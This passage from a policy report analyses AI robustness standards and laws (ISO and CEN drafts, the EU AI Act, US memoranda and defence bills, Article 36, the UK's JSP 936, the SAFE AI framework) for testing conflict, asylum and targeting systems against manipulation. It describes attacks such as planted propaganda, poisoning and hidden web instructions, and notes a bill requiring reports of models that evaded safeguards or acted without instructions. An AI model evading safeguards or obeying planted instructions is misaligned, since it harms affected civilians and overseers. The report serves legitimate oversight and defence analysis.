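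The draft, ISO (2025), requires an organisation to describe where it will use the system and which changes the system should withstand. The organisation must then test the system against those changes, separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. One permitted method measures how far performance drops under unusual conditions, and another measures the share of test cases that fail. For both, the organisation must set and justify a threshold before the assessment, but the draft gives no number. A developer who sets no threshold at the outset can set one during development, after looking at the system's baseline performance, and so can choose a threshold the system will probably meet.

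The draft also includes methods that estimate robustness from a network's mathematical properties, such as the curvature of its output. It allows these only for comparing models, so a supplier cannot show that a system passes with such a score alone.

The draft covers deliberate manipulation only briefly. It suggests measuring how often the system gives a wrong answer when an attacker can change the input by no more than a fixed amount. This method suits images better than text, because there is no natural way to measure how much a word such as "unprovoked" changes a sentence.

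In one of the draft's examples, a speech system built for the German of Germany may also need a test on Austrian German, so that users know what to expect if they use it in Austria. The agency could apply the same reasoning to regional varieties of Hausa.

Companies that follow the European standards for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with it once the European Commission has accepted the standards. The Commission asked for them by April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. In July 2026 a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), showed the quality management standard as published and the risk management and cybersecurity standards as still in development. Work on robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate robustness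 standard. DIN had previously listed a joint project on accuracy and robustness, which began in May 2025.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes closest to what the agency needs. It has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming, events that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria. It aims for an "appropriate" level of security and does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in writing. That flexibility may help an agency that works in Hausa, for which few testing tools exist, but it could also give a supplier an excuse for weak tests.

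The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation. A press release an army writes from scratch to mislead readers doesn't clearly fit that definition. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft, lists it as submitted for consultation on 7 May 2026 and not harmonised, so following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

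Humanitarian organisations may also have little influence on the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the earlier consultation has a positive outcome. The committee will then address consultation comments only in the next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, an objection to its definition of an adversarial example would not change the first edition.

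ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has already finished its AI security standard, EN 304 223. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal, including appropriate testing, regular security updates and monitoring of the system's behaviour. It identifies who is mainly responsible for each principle, which helps when one organisation builds a model and another adapts it. A companion document explains how to check whether a system conforms. The requirements describe a secure process at a high level and don't set a limit on how many missed attacks the agency should accept.

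NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues write that organisations following it should specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting will matter. The framework also provides for "use-case profiles", which adapt the guidance to a sector such as finance or healthcare. A profile could be written for conflict monitoring. Evaluators can use NIST's taxonomy of attacks to help write a threat model, and its draft method for tailored evaluations to help plan the test.

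| Standard | Status in late 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2021 and 2023 | An overview of methods, and a method for proofs |
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 | Draft, voting closed | A test procedure; the user sets the threshold |
| European AI risk management | Draft | A process; the provider sets the criteria |
| European AI cybersecurity | Draft, submitted for consultation in May 2026 | Requirements for tests and acceptance criteria |
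| European AI robustness | Separate project since August 2026 | No published text |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published in December 2025 | Baseline security principles |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary, in use since 2023 | Questions and a process |

For now, the agency could use NIST's questions to define the decision, the ISO draft to structure the test and ETSI's principles to check the supplier's security. It would still have to set its own pass mark and write its own Hausa propaganda for the test.

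Ziosi and colleagues caution that most AI risk standards cover systems built for one task and largely predate general-purpose models. These standards fit a language model less well because its behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools.

### When a result expires

A pass applies to one version of a system, one range of reports and the attackers that the evaluators considered. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their "lifecycle", but as Nolte and colleagues point out, it defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent".

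Under the ISO draft, the operator of a system in use must regularly collect representative data and check the system against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is high. A full re-evaluation repeats the initial tests and records how the system and its conditions of use have changed. A system that keeps learning needs tests on both old and new data. Moving to different hardware also calls for a check, because it can change the precision of the model's arithmetic.

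Using the original thresholds to test each update prevents a gradual decline. If the agency instead accepted any update that was no more than 1 percentage point worse than the previous version, then after ten updates the system could be 10 points worse than the one that passed.

These changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What software can repeat | What needs people |
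|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any label may change | The whole fixed test set | New attempts by human testers |
| Prompt (the model's instructions) | The balance between the two errors may shift | The whole fixed test set | A review of labels that changed |
| Data source | New outlets bring new styles and new ways to plant material | Old reports and duplicate checks | An updated threat model and confirmed reports from the source |
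| Language | Transcription and translation may fail in new ways | Very little | Writers, coders and a new test set |
| Region | The armed groups and the meaning of familiar phrases differ | Old reports, to catch new faults | Local coders and local examples |
| Adversary | The new manipulator may have other aims, skills or access | Old attacks | A new threat model and new attacks |

A change in the reviewers' workload also invalidates a test result. If they had ten minutes per report during the test and now have two, the catch rate measured then no longer applies.

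The automatic part takes little work, because software can rerun the fixed test set on each new version. For each report, it should compare the new version's label with the approved version's. If both versions fail on 20 reports, the score is unchanged, but 12 of the new version's failures could be on reports the old one labeled correctly. Reviewers who had learned the old version's weaknesses would not know to watch for the new ones.

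Regular checks also help when a supplier runs the model on its own servers and may change it without notice. If an update changes 1% of labels, rerunning 50 randomly chosen reports would reveal the change only about 40% of the time, while rerunning 400 would reveal it 98% of the time. These figures hold only if the system always gives a report the same label when nothing has changed. If it doesn't, the agency needs to know how much labels normally vary, or it will mistake that variation for an update.

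Automatic checks are much better at detecting a change than at showing that the new version is safe, because the developer may have trained it on the old attacks. People still have to write and confirm new attacks and repeat the test of the reviewers.

Not every trigger requires all of this work. For a small change to the instructions, the agency could run the automatic part first and call in the testers only if the labels change more than usual. Meanwhile, it can keep using the approved version or have a person code every report from the original source.

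A result can also go out of date even if the agency changes nothing. In the original threat model, one press office writer produced 20 drafts in an afternoon. With a chatbot, the same writer might produce 200. According to the earlier forecast for the original system, that would raise the French failure rate from 20% to about 29%. Every approval therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. The ISO draft leaves the interval to the organisation's risk assessment. In an active conflict, six months would be a reasonable starting point, and the agency could shorten it if new attacks start succeeding.

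### Approving a model or approving a use

A supplier may offer the agency a model that has already passed a robustness test. The result is useful, particularly when it covers work the agency can't do itself, such as examining the training data for poisoning. But it can't show whether the Hausa translation is good enough, whether three newspapers have copied one press release or whether the reviewer has time to check. Nolte and colleagues describe the same gap in European law, where the Act's requirements apply to whole systems while most machine-learning research concerns models. The Act doesn't clearly distinguish between the two.

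Approval covers the use of a system for a particular decision, with particular sources, languages, users and likely manipulators. The European risk management draft similarly ties acceptable risk to a system's intended purpose and includes misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. In the invented results, the software missed far fewer French-language attacks than the coders did, so it could improve the protection officer's map. But the same software made 6 false allegations in French, compared with the coders' 3, which is a reason not to use it for a public report that names perpetrators.

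A new use can also create a new adversary. Suppose another department starts using the map to decide which districts receive cash. Local officials who had no interest in the labels now have a reason to make battles look like attacks on civilians. The software hasn't changed, but the earlier test, which covered the armed group's writers, may not reflect what these officials can do.

An approval should therefore be narrow enough for a busy official to recognise when it no longer applies. The agency might approve one named version of the system for six months to label French newspaper reports from the border region for the protection map, provided that a reviewer sees the original article. The approval would not cover Hausa broadcasts, public accusations or decisions about cash until the evaluators had tested those uses.

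## What the law requires of governments and armed forces

An aid agency that approves its own software for six months at a time is following its own rule, but governments and armed forces must also follow rules that others wrote. To apply any of those rules, an official needs to know which systems it covers, what testing it requires, what must wait until the tests are done, who can waive the requirement, and what happens if the rule is broken.

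The European Union has the broadest binding rule, but it exempts military and national-security uses, and its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The US Defense Department has the clearest language about an opponent who fights back, but it covers only weapons, not the software that helps choose their targets.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Most of the technical requirements in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

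The list includes police tools that assess how likely someone is to commit a crime or become the victim of one, judge how reliable a piece of evidence is, or profile people during an investigation. In migration, it covers tools that estimate the security or health risk posed by a person who wants to enter, help officials examine asylum or visa applications, or identify people at the border other than by checking their travel documents. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, which could include cash support for refugees inside the EU.

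A tool like the Home Office's interview summaries would fall into the asylum category if a German or Dutch ministry used it. But a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only prepares material for an official. The supplier decides whether the exemption applies and records its reasons. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Whether interview summaries are exempt would depend on the disputed question, described earlier, of how much a summary influences an official who must also read the evidence.

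The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include labelling reports of violence, forecasting displacement or answering refugees' questions. The Act applies to an aid agency based in Paris, but the agency could use the border-region software without meeting any of the high-risk requirements.

### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As part of cybersecurity, the system must withstand deliberate attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with the trained model, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks that extract confidential data.

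Article 9 requires the supplier to test the system before selling it or putting it into service, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Together, the two articles imply some testing against manipulation, since a supplier could hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it. Neither article specifies a method, an attack budget or a pass mark, and the technical standards that should supply these details are mostly unfinished.

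Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires "adversarial testing" from the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models. Those tests are meant to find large-scale dangers, so a model that mislabels Hausa radio reports could still pass them. The small free models that Muki and Owolabi tested are far below the size at which the Act presumes such dangers.

Nolte and colleagues identify several points in Article 15 that a supplier could interpret in its own favour, including the level of protection required. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors but only "resilient" against attacks. They infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, because a supplier has more control over its own faults than over what attackers do. That reasoning suits a medical device better than an asylum system, which will normally encounter some people with a reason to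 deceive it. The Act allows some risk to remain from both errors and attacks, as long as that risk is acceptable.

Article 15 also leaves the choice of measure open. Researchers often express robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and altered inputs, so a supplier that picks a flattering measure of accuracy also gets a flattering measure of robustness. In the first border-region test, a supplier could truthfully state that 76% of the correct Hausa labels stayed correct after a hostile edit, or that the system was right both before and after the edit on only 57% of reports.

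Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring an assessment of each component, such as the training data, the model and its inputs, and then a combined result for the system. They warn that the components can depend on one another. If transcription, translation and labelling each withstand 95% of attacks and fail independently, the whole chain withstands only 0.95³, or about 86%. An attacker who knows the weakest component will succeed more often than the remaining 14%, so testing each component separately is a poor way to judge the whole chain.

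The article's list of measures is aimed at "AI-specific" weaknesses, but it is also hard to say which weaknesses those are. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific. Obeying a hidden instruction in a web page counts as AI-specific under this test, because a program with fixed rules would ignore the instruction. Being fooled by three newspapers that reprint one army statement does not count, because a simple program that counts sources would make the same mistake. A supplier could therefore take every measure on the list without testing for this second weakness, which is easier to exploit, although the general duty to withstand attacks might still cover it.

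A supplier with a certificate under the EU's separate Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. But that Act defines cybersecurity to include accidents as well as attacks, so an official who receives such a certificate should check whether anyone tried to manipulate the model or only examined the servers around it.

### Who checks, and who can skip the check

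Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into service, its supplier must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For nearly all the police, asylum and benefits uses on the list, the supplier carries out this assessment itself. But biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance, need an outside assessor if the supplier has not fully applied the official standards or if no such standards exist. When the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, the outside assessor is the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

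Under the waiver in Article 46, the regulator can allow a system into use for a limited time before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons including public security and the protection of life. In an emergency, the police or a civil protection agency can start using the system first and apply for permission during or soon after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

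Formally, this waives the procedure but not the requirements, because the regulator may agree only if it concludes that the system meets them, including those in Article 15. But it has to reach that conclusion before the evidence is complete. Discarding the results also does little for someone the police have already detained because of them.

A supplier that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the regulator can order the system off the market. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

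None of this yet binds a police force or an asylum office. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them:

| Systems | Date by which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
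| Older AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases | 31 December 2030 |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An asylum ministry that buys a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applies to it.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private company. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act still covers a border police force's use of a surveillance system that an intelligence service also uses. But the exclusion gives governments a reason to describe a system as a national-security tool, and the people the system affects may have no way to challenge that description.

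### American civilian agencies

The US rule for civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The "principal basis" test is narrower than the EU's "materially influence" test. A risk score that determines who gets a second interview would probably meet the US test, but a summary that an official reads alongside the full file might not.

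Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and must prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If the supplier will not share the model or its data, the agency must test the system by submitting queries and examining the answers. A black-box attacker has the same access, so this would be a natural starting point for an adversarial evaluation. But the memorandum does not require testers to act as attackers, and an agency could comply using only non-adversarial inputs.

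Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Publication is a safeguard, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. Small pilots can also go ahead without meeting all the requirements, even though a pilot can give a real applicant a wrong answer.

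An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the memorandum. The memorandum provides for no fines or outside regulator, and it does not cover national-security systems.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department, which also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), has had a rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version dates from January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

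The directive requires realistic testing to show that these weapons will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what works, so testing against one fixed set of decoys would not be enough. For the weapons that need senior approval, top officials review the design before formal development and the finished weapon before it is issued to forces. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews, except the legal review, for urgent military need.

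The directive covers only weapons. Software that ranks buildings as possible targets and passes the list to an officer does not fire anything itself, so it does not need this testing even if the officer approves nearly every suggestion. The directive is also an internal order, so the department's leaders can rewrite it, and the chain of command decides the consequences of a breach.

### What the Senate committee proposed

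The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put much of the directive into law. It went to the full chamber on 15 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the department's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive adversaries. An operational test examines a whole system with its real users, which goes well beyond a supplier's test of a model. The office would take on this work while facing a large budget cut. The draft would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

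The directive already contained the phrase about adversaries, so the larger change is in scope. The draft covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, which seems at first to include decision-support systems.

The draft's risk levels for AI capabilities are less reassuring. A capability belongs in the higher of two levels if it uses personal data protected by US privacy or health law, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission. Unlike the equivalent definition for autonomous weapons, this one does not refer to human life and safety. A targeting tool that failed to detect a family in a building might not reach the higher level if the strike still destroyed its target.

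The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. One difference is that the committee changed "continuous and rigorous" human oversight to "appropriate" human oversight. The following details come from the Coons–Reed version.

An under secretary would check each system twice. The first check, before development, is whether plans exist for realistic tests before fielding, including tests of "possible adversary actions". The second, before fielding, covers safety and cybersecurity features, training, an updated legal review and arrangements for monitoring changes in data and use, but not the results of the planned tests. A separate clause makes the test office responsible for those tests but sets no deadline. The department could therefore field a system that has a test plan but no results,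 although the senators presumably meant testing to come first.

The same clause does apply to every purchasing route, whether or not the test office was already overseeing the programme, so the department could not avoid the test by buying the software through a faster route.

Each approval would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved. The variant rule suits a missile with a new casing better than a language model, whose errors can change with a different version or set of instructions. The Coons–Reed bill does require tests of later changes, but the head of the test office decides which changes need them.

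The under secretary could waive the updated legal review, even for more than a year, if forces were deploying the system in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The bill has no equivalent waiver for testing. It is odd to make the legal review the requirement that can be waived, because the law of war matters most in a real conflict.

The bill also lists exceptions, including unarmed platforms, mines, non-lethal cyber tools and defences against incoming attacks. A weapon without continuous human monitoring can also qualify if the secretary finds it safer than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

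Another exception could undo the wider scope. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and the testing clause covers only systems that are not excluded. A tool that nominates targets could count as an AI capability, which the bill covers, or as a semi-autonomous system that isn't a weapon, which it doesn't, and the bill does not define "artificial intelligence capability". A lawyer could argue that the exceptions were never meant to remove decision-support software, because the bill introduces them as a list of autonomous weapons. But a rule intended to cover such software should not depend on that argument.

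The bill sets no penalty for a breach. The secretary would report to Congress every year until 2037, and Congress could respond by withholding money.

Senate Bill 4784 would require the secretary to appoint a senior official for "adversarial artificial intelligence" by 1 March 2027 and adopt a strategy by 15 January 2028. The bill's definition of the term relies on NIST's taxonomy of attacks and includes poisoning and evasion. The department would also have to brief Congress on how well it can monitor systems in use for signs of manipulation. These steps could lead to better tests, but they would not make testing a condition of use.

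### The bill released in December

The committee's clause is still a proposal. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' bills as they stood in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its bill, but the full Senate had not yet passed the committee's.

*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the text that the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December 2026 as the final version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was then a bill awaiting votes and the president's signature.

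Its part on research and testing has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, an alternative route for testing certain programmes, and a pilot of automated data security for AI systems. None of the section titles in that part mentions adaptive adversaries. The negotiators may still have kept the clause elsewhere, because the Senate committee had placed it among the provisions on AI rather than those on testing. Officials should find the clause's wording in the Act as signed before relying on it.

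### Reports and second sources instead of tests

Two other bills would have the Pentagon manage the risk without a test before use. One, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, covers companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's main requirements. The secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would then report on their security practices, on who has access to their models, and on past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

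These reports would give the Pentagon information that it can't get by testing from outside. But a company can only report a weakness that somebody has found, and the bill does not require anyone to look for one before the military starts using the model. The threshold would also exclude a small supplier that adapts a free model for an intelligence unit. Vincent's account mentions no waiver or specific penalty, and the bill relies on the department's power as a customer.

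Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), for the first five years the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

This proposal directly addresses decision-support systems, and it could catch manipulation that no tester had foreseen. A ground observer won't be misled by a pattern designed to confuse an image classifier. But a convincing decoy tank may fool the observer too, and an analyst who checks the target against the same planted report the system used has not consulted an independent source. The requirement would therefore be useful alongside testing, though a weak substitute for it.

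### Reviewing new weapons under international law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each state party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

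The article does not prescribe any test. Reviewers normally consider how a state expects to use the weapon and need not imagine every possible misuse, but they do need to consider enemy deception, because any army expects it. If opponents can paint a pattern on a lorry that makes an autonomous weapon attack the cars around it, that bears on whether the weapon can distinguish civilians from fighters, as the law requires. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about manipulation, which is available only if engineers have run the tests.

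Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems need a review. On a narrow reading, a weapon or means of warfare is something that causes harm, and a program that lists targets harms nobody until someone fires. Supporters of this reading can add that a broader one would require states to review maps, radios and spreadsheets. On a broad reading, the way an armed force selects its targets is part of its method of warfare, and it would be strange to review a bomb in detail but not the software that determines where it lands.

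The most workable way to decide which AI systems need legal review is to ask how their output is used. A system that nominates people or buildings for attack, or estimates how many civilians a strike would kill, contributes directly to the decision to use force, while one that schedules fuel deliveries does not. The words "method of warfare" can support this distinction, but no international court has confirmed it, and a government that prefers the narrow reading can choose not to review its targeting software.

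The article contains no waiver, so a state cannot excuse itself on grounds of urgency. Enforcement is much weaker than the obligation itself. A state that skips a review breaks its obligation to the other parties, but other governments will rarely know, because the state does not have to publish its reviews and no inspector asks for them.

### Britain's policy for military AI

The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a policy called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It avoids the main weakness of the American directive because it applies to AI throughout defence, including programs that advise officers as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

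Teams must assess a system's risks and check its performance from the first plans to its use on operations. They must also consider security threats particular to AI. The higher the ethical risk, the more senior the person who must approve the project, and the most serious cases go to ministers. This resembles the documented judgement described earlier as one kind of pass mark. It makes a named person responsible but does not set how many attacks a system must withstand.

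JSP 936 is an internal policy, like Directive 3000.09. The ministry that must follow it can also change it or allow exceptions, and a breach leads to internal consequences instead of a fine. People outside the ministry will seldom see the evidence behind an approval.

### The uses that no rule reaches

The table sets out the answers for each rule and for the two main American proposals.

| Rule | Systems | Testing against manipulation | Before what | Waiver | Breach |
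|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Listed high-risk uses; no military or national-security use | Implied; no method or pass mark | Sale or first use | Regulator, for a limited time | Fines, withdrawal from the market |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Civilian AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions | Not specified | First use, with an exception for pilots | The agency's own AI officer | The agency must stop using the system |
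| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Explicit | Fielding | Deputy secretary, for senior reviews | Internal |
| Coons–Reed bill (proposal) | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with exceptions | Explicit | Planned before fielding; no fixed deadline | Under secretary, for the legal review only | Reports to Congress |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (proposal) | Models from large AI contractors | None; reports only | Not tied to first use | None reported | No specific penalty reported |
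| Article 36 | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Not specified | Adoption, and at earlier stages | None | Responsibility to other states |
| UK JSP 936 | All AI in defence | General duty to consider AI security threats | Use on operations | Internal | Internal |

Two rules explicitly call for adversarial testing, and a third implies it. Both explicit rules are American and military; one applies only to weapons, and the other is still a bill. The third, the EU AI Act, has not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. Police and asylum systems, whose errors fall on people with little power to object, depend on what the EU Act implies and on whatever an American agency chooses to include in its tests.

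The five uses introduced at the beginning fare very differently:

- **Recording violence.** No rule here requires a humanitarian organisation to test a classifier of conflict reports. A US civilian agency would have to test one only if the labels became a principal basis for significant decisions.
- **Forecasting crises and allocating aid.** The EU's list covers decisions by public authorities about a person's eligibility for essential benefits. It does not cover a forecast that sends food to one district instead of another.
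- **Answering displaced people's questions.** A charity's chatbot is on no high-risk list, even if a false answer sends someone to a fake registration site.
- **Assessing asylum claims.** The EU rules will reach many of these tools, unless the supplier successfully argues that they only prepare material. They will not reach the Home Office's tools, because Britain has left the EU, and JSP 936 covers only defence.
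- **Identifying and ranking targets.** Britain's policy covers this software and the American directive does not. Article 36 covers it on the broad reading, and the Coons–Reed bill would do so only if its exception for systems that are not weapons did not apply.

Intelligence agencies fall into a separate gap in the law. The EU Act excludes national security, the American memorandum excludes national-security systems, and military rules may not apply to a civilian service that compiles a list of suspects.

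Data can also pass from an unregulated use to a regulated one. Suppose a charity's untested classifier labels an attack on a village as a battle, and a defence ministry buys the resulting database for a targeting tool. The ministry might test its own tool thoroughly and still feed it the false label, because none of these rules requires the charity to test its classifier.

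## How humanitarian organisations approve AI systems

A charity that wants to use AI to label reports of violence usually needs no outside approval. The most detailed guidance for such organisations, a framework called SAFE AI, appeared in May 2026. It is voluntary, and it advises them to consider deliberate manipulation but doesn't require them to test for it.

### Why national law often does not reach them

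The United Nations is immune from lawsuits in national courts unless it agrees to be sued. A 1946 convention grants this immunity, which extends to bodies such as the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people, and victims later sued in New York. The convention also obliges the UN to offer another way of settling private claims, but the UN had refused to consider theirs. A US appeals court still upheld the immunity in 2016. Since the immunity held even in that case, a family that a UN agency's software wrongly left off a food list has little hope of a court hearing its claim.

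The ICRC is formally a private Swiss association, but agreements with more than 100 governments give it similar immunity. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies generally have no such immunity and must follow their own country's law.

Without these immunities, a government at war could use its own courts to obtain the names of people who had received help or described an attack. AI testing raises the same concern. In the border-region example, a national regulator with the power to inspect the agency's test results would belong to the same state as the army press office, and the results list the wording that fools the software.

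Ordinary charities have no immunity, but several countries may each regulate part of their work. A charity might have its headquarters in New York, its servers in Ireland, a software supplier in California and its staff in Niger, and no single regulator would oversee the whole decision. Data protection law has the widest reach, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to a charity established in the EU even when it handles data about people elsewhere. The regulation requires regular tests of the measures that keep personal data secure. But an army statement that describes a massacre as a battle need not involve any personal data, and the EU AI Act doesn't class using AI on such statements as high-risk.

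Complaints from the people affected are unlikely to fill the gap. The protection officer would never arrive in the village, and survivors there would have no refusal letter to appeal against. The organisation that made the decision usually runs any complaints line, and people who depend on that organisation for food may hesitate to call.

### How SAFE AI grades risk

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) offers organisations in this position a shared procedure. The British government funded the work. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. A companion volume by McElhinney and colleagues contains the questionnaires and record forms. The framework is not binding, and organisations that follow it do not receive a certificate.

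It sorts uses of AI into three tiers, and the tier determines how much work an organisation must do:

| Tier | Typical use | Expected time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal, advisory and easy to reverse | 1 to 2 days | A short impact assessment and a short public record |
| 2 | Shapes priorities or targeting, with a person overseeing it | 1 to 2 weeks | A full assessment, technical checks and some community involvement |
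| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | All of this, plus full community co-design and probably outside specialists |

An organisation that is unsure which tier applies must choose the higher one. The agency should choose Tier 3 for the border-region software, because the companion volume lists work in conflict-affected areas among the features of Tier 3, and a missed attack can leave survivors without protection. The software also resembles a Tier 2 system, because it influences where staff go and a reviewer can change each label.

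An agency that chose Tier 2 and took the timetable literally would have no time for a test like the invented one. In that test, the writers spent about 140 hours, or two weeks' work for two people, on the repeated-attempts stage alone, before anyone had tested the human reviewers.

### What each gate requires

The framework has four stages, each ending in a "decision gate" at which the organisation must decide whether to go on.

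| Gate | What the organisation decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| After the concept | Whether the problem is real and AI is the right tool | A description of the problem that doesn't mention AI, checks on data and consent, and a named senior owner |
| After the design | Whether the design is safe enough to build | Risks and remedies, reasons for the choice of model, and proof that affected people shaped the design |
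| Before deployment | Whether the finished system can go live | Test results, remaining risks rated low, medium or high, and a performance baseline |
| During use | Whether to continue, adjust, call in the supplier, pause or stop | Monitoring results, complaints and incident reports |

An organisation should stop at the first gate if affected people would have no way to challenge a decision, or if nobody can be held responsible for it. It should also stop if its main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or a donor's wishes, unless it can fix the problem. McElhinney and colleagues count a documented decision not to use AI as a success, which helps staff who have to reject a project their director supports.

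The third gate can halt a system that passed the first two. Before approving a system, the organisation must record the performance levels it considers acceptable and name the person who can switch it off. These requirements are among the strongest parts of the framework, because a later decline is hard to prove without a baseline. But the organisation chooses the measures and the levels itself, as it would under the ISO draft.

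The fourth gate applies for as long as the system is in use. Community-facing or heavily used systems in Tiers 2 and 3 need a formal review at least every three months, and someone must read through a language model's outputs every month. A new model version, a new data source or an escalation in the conflict requires an immediate review. The border-region agency, which approved its software for six months, would have to reassess it after three.

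### Questions about manipulation, but no required test

Manipulation comes up at several points. At the design gate, an organisation must consider whether data poisoning or coordinated disinformation could compromise its inputs, and whether a supplier could be hostile, for example under pressure from a state. It must also consider whether staff might mistake one AI system's output for independent confirmation of another's, much as readers might when three newspapers reprint one army statement.

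The pre-deployment technical checklist includes the question "How will we protect against cyber and adversarial attacks?" A post-deployment prompt covers arranging red teaming "on a defined cycle". Signs that users are gaming the system or hiding instructions in their inputs should trigger a review. The companion volume lists red teaming among the skills needed to check Tier 3 systems.

An organisation could answer all of these questions in writing without anyone attempting an attack. The framework leaves testing methods to each organisation's existing practices, and few aid agencies already run adversarial tests such as writing hostile press releases in Hausa. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that their tools include neither a minimum set of tests for each tier nor performance thresholds. They plan to develop these in a second phase, which still needs funding.

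The order of the questions is also a weakness. The clearest prompt about adversarial testing comes in the fourth stage, when people already depend on the system. Yet according to the framework, compromised inputs produce compromised outputs in ways that monitoring cannot easily catch. If that is right, an organisation should test for this problem before deployment, when it can still control the inputs and knows the correct answers.

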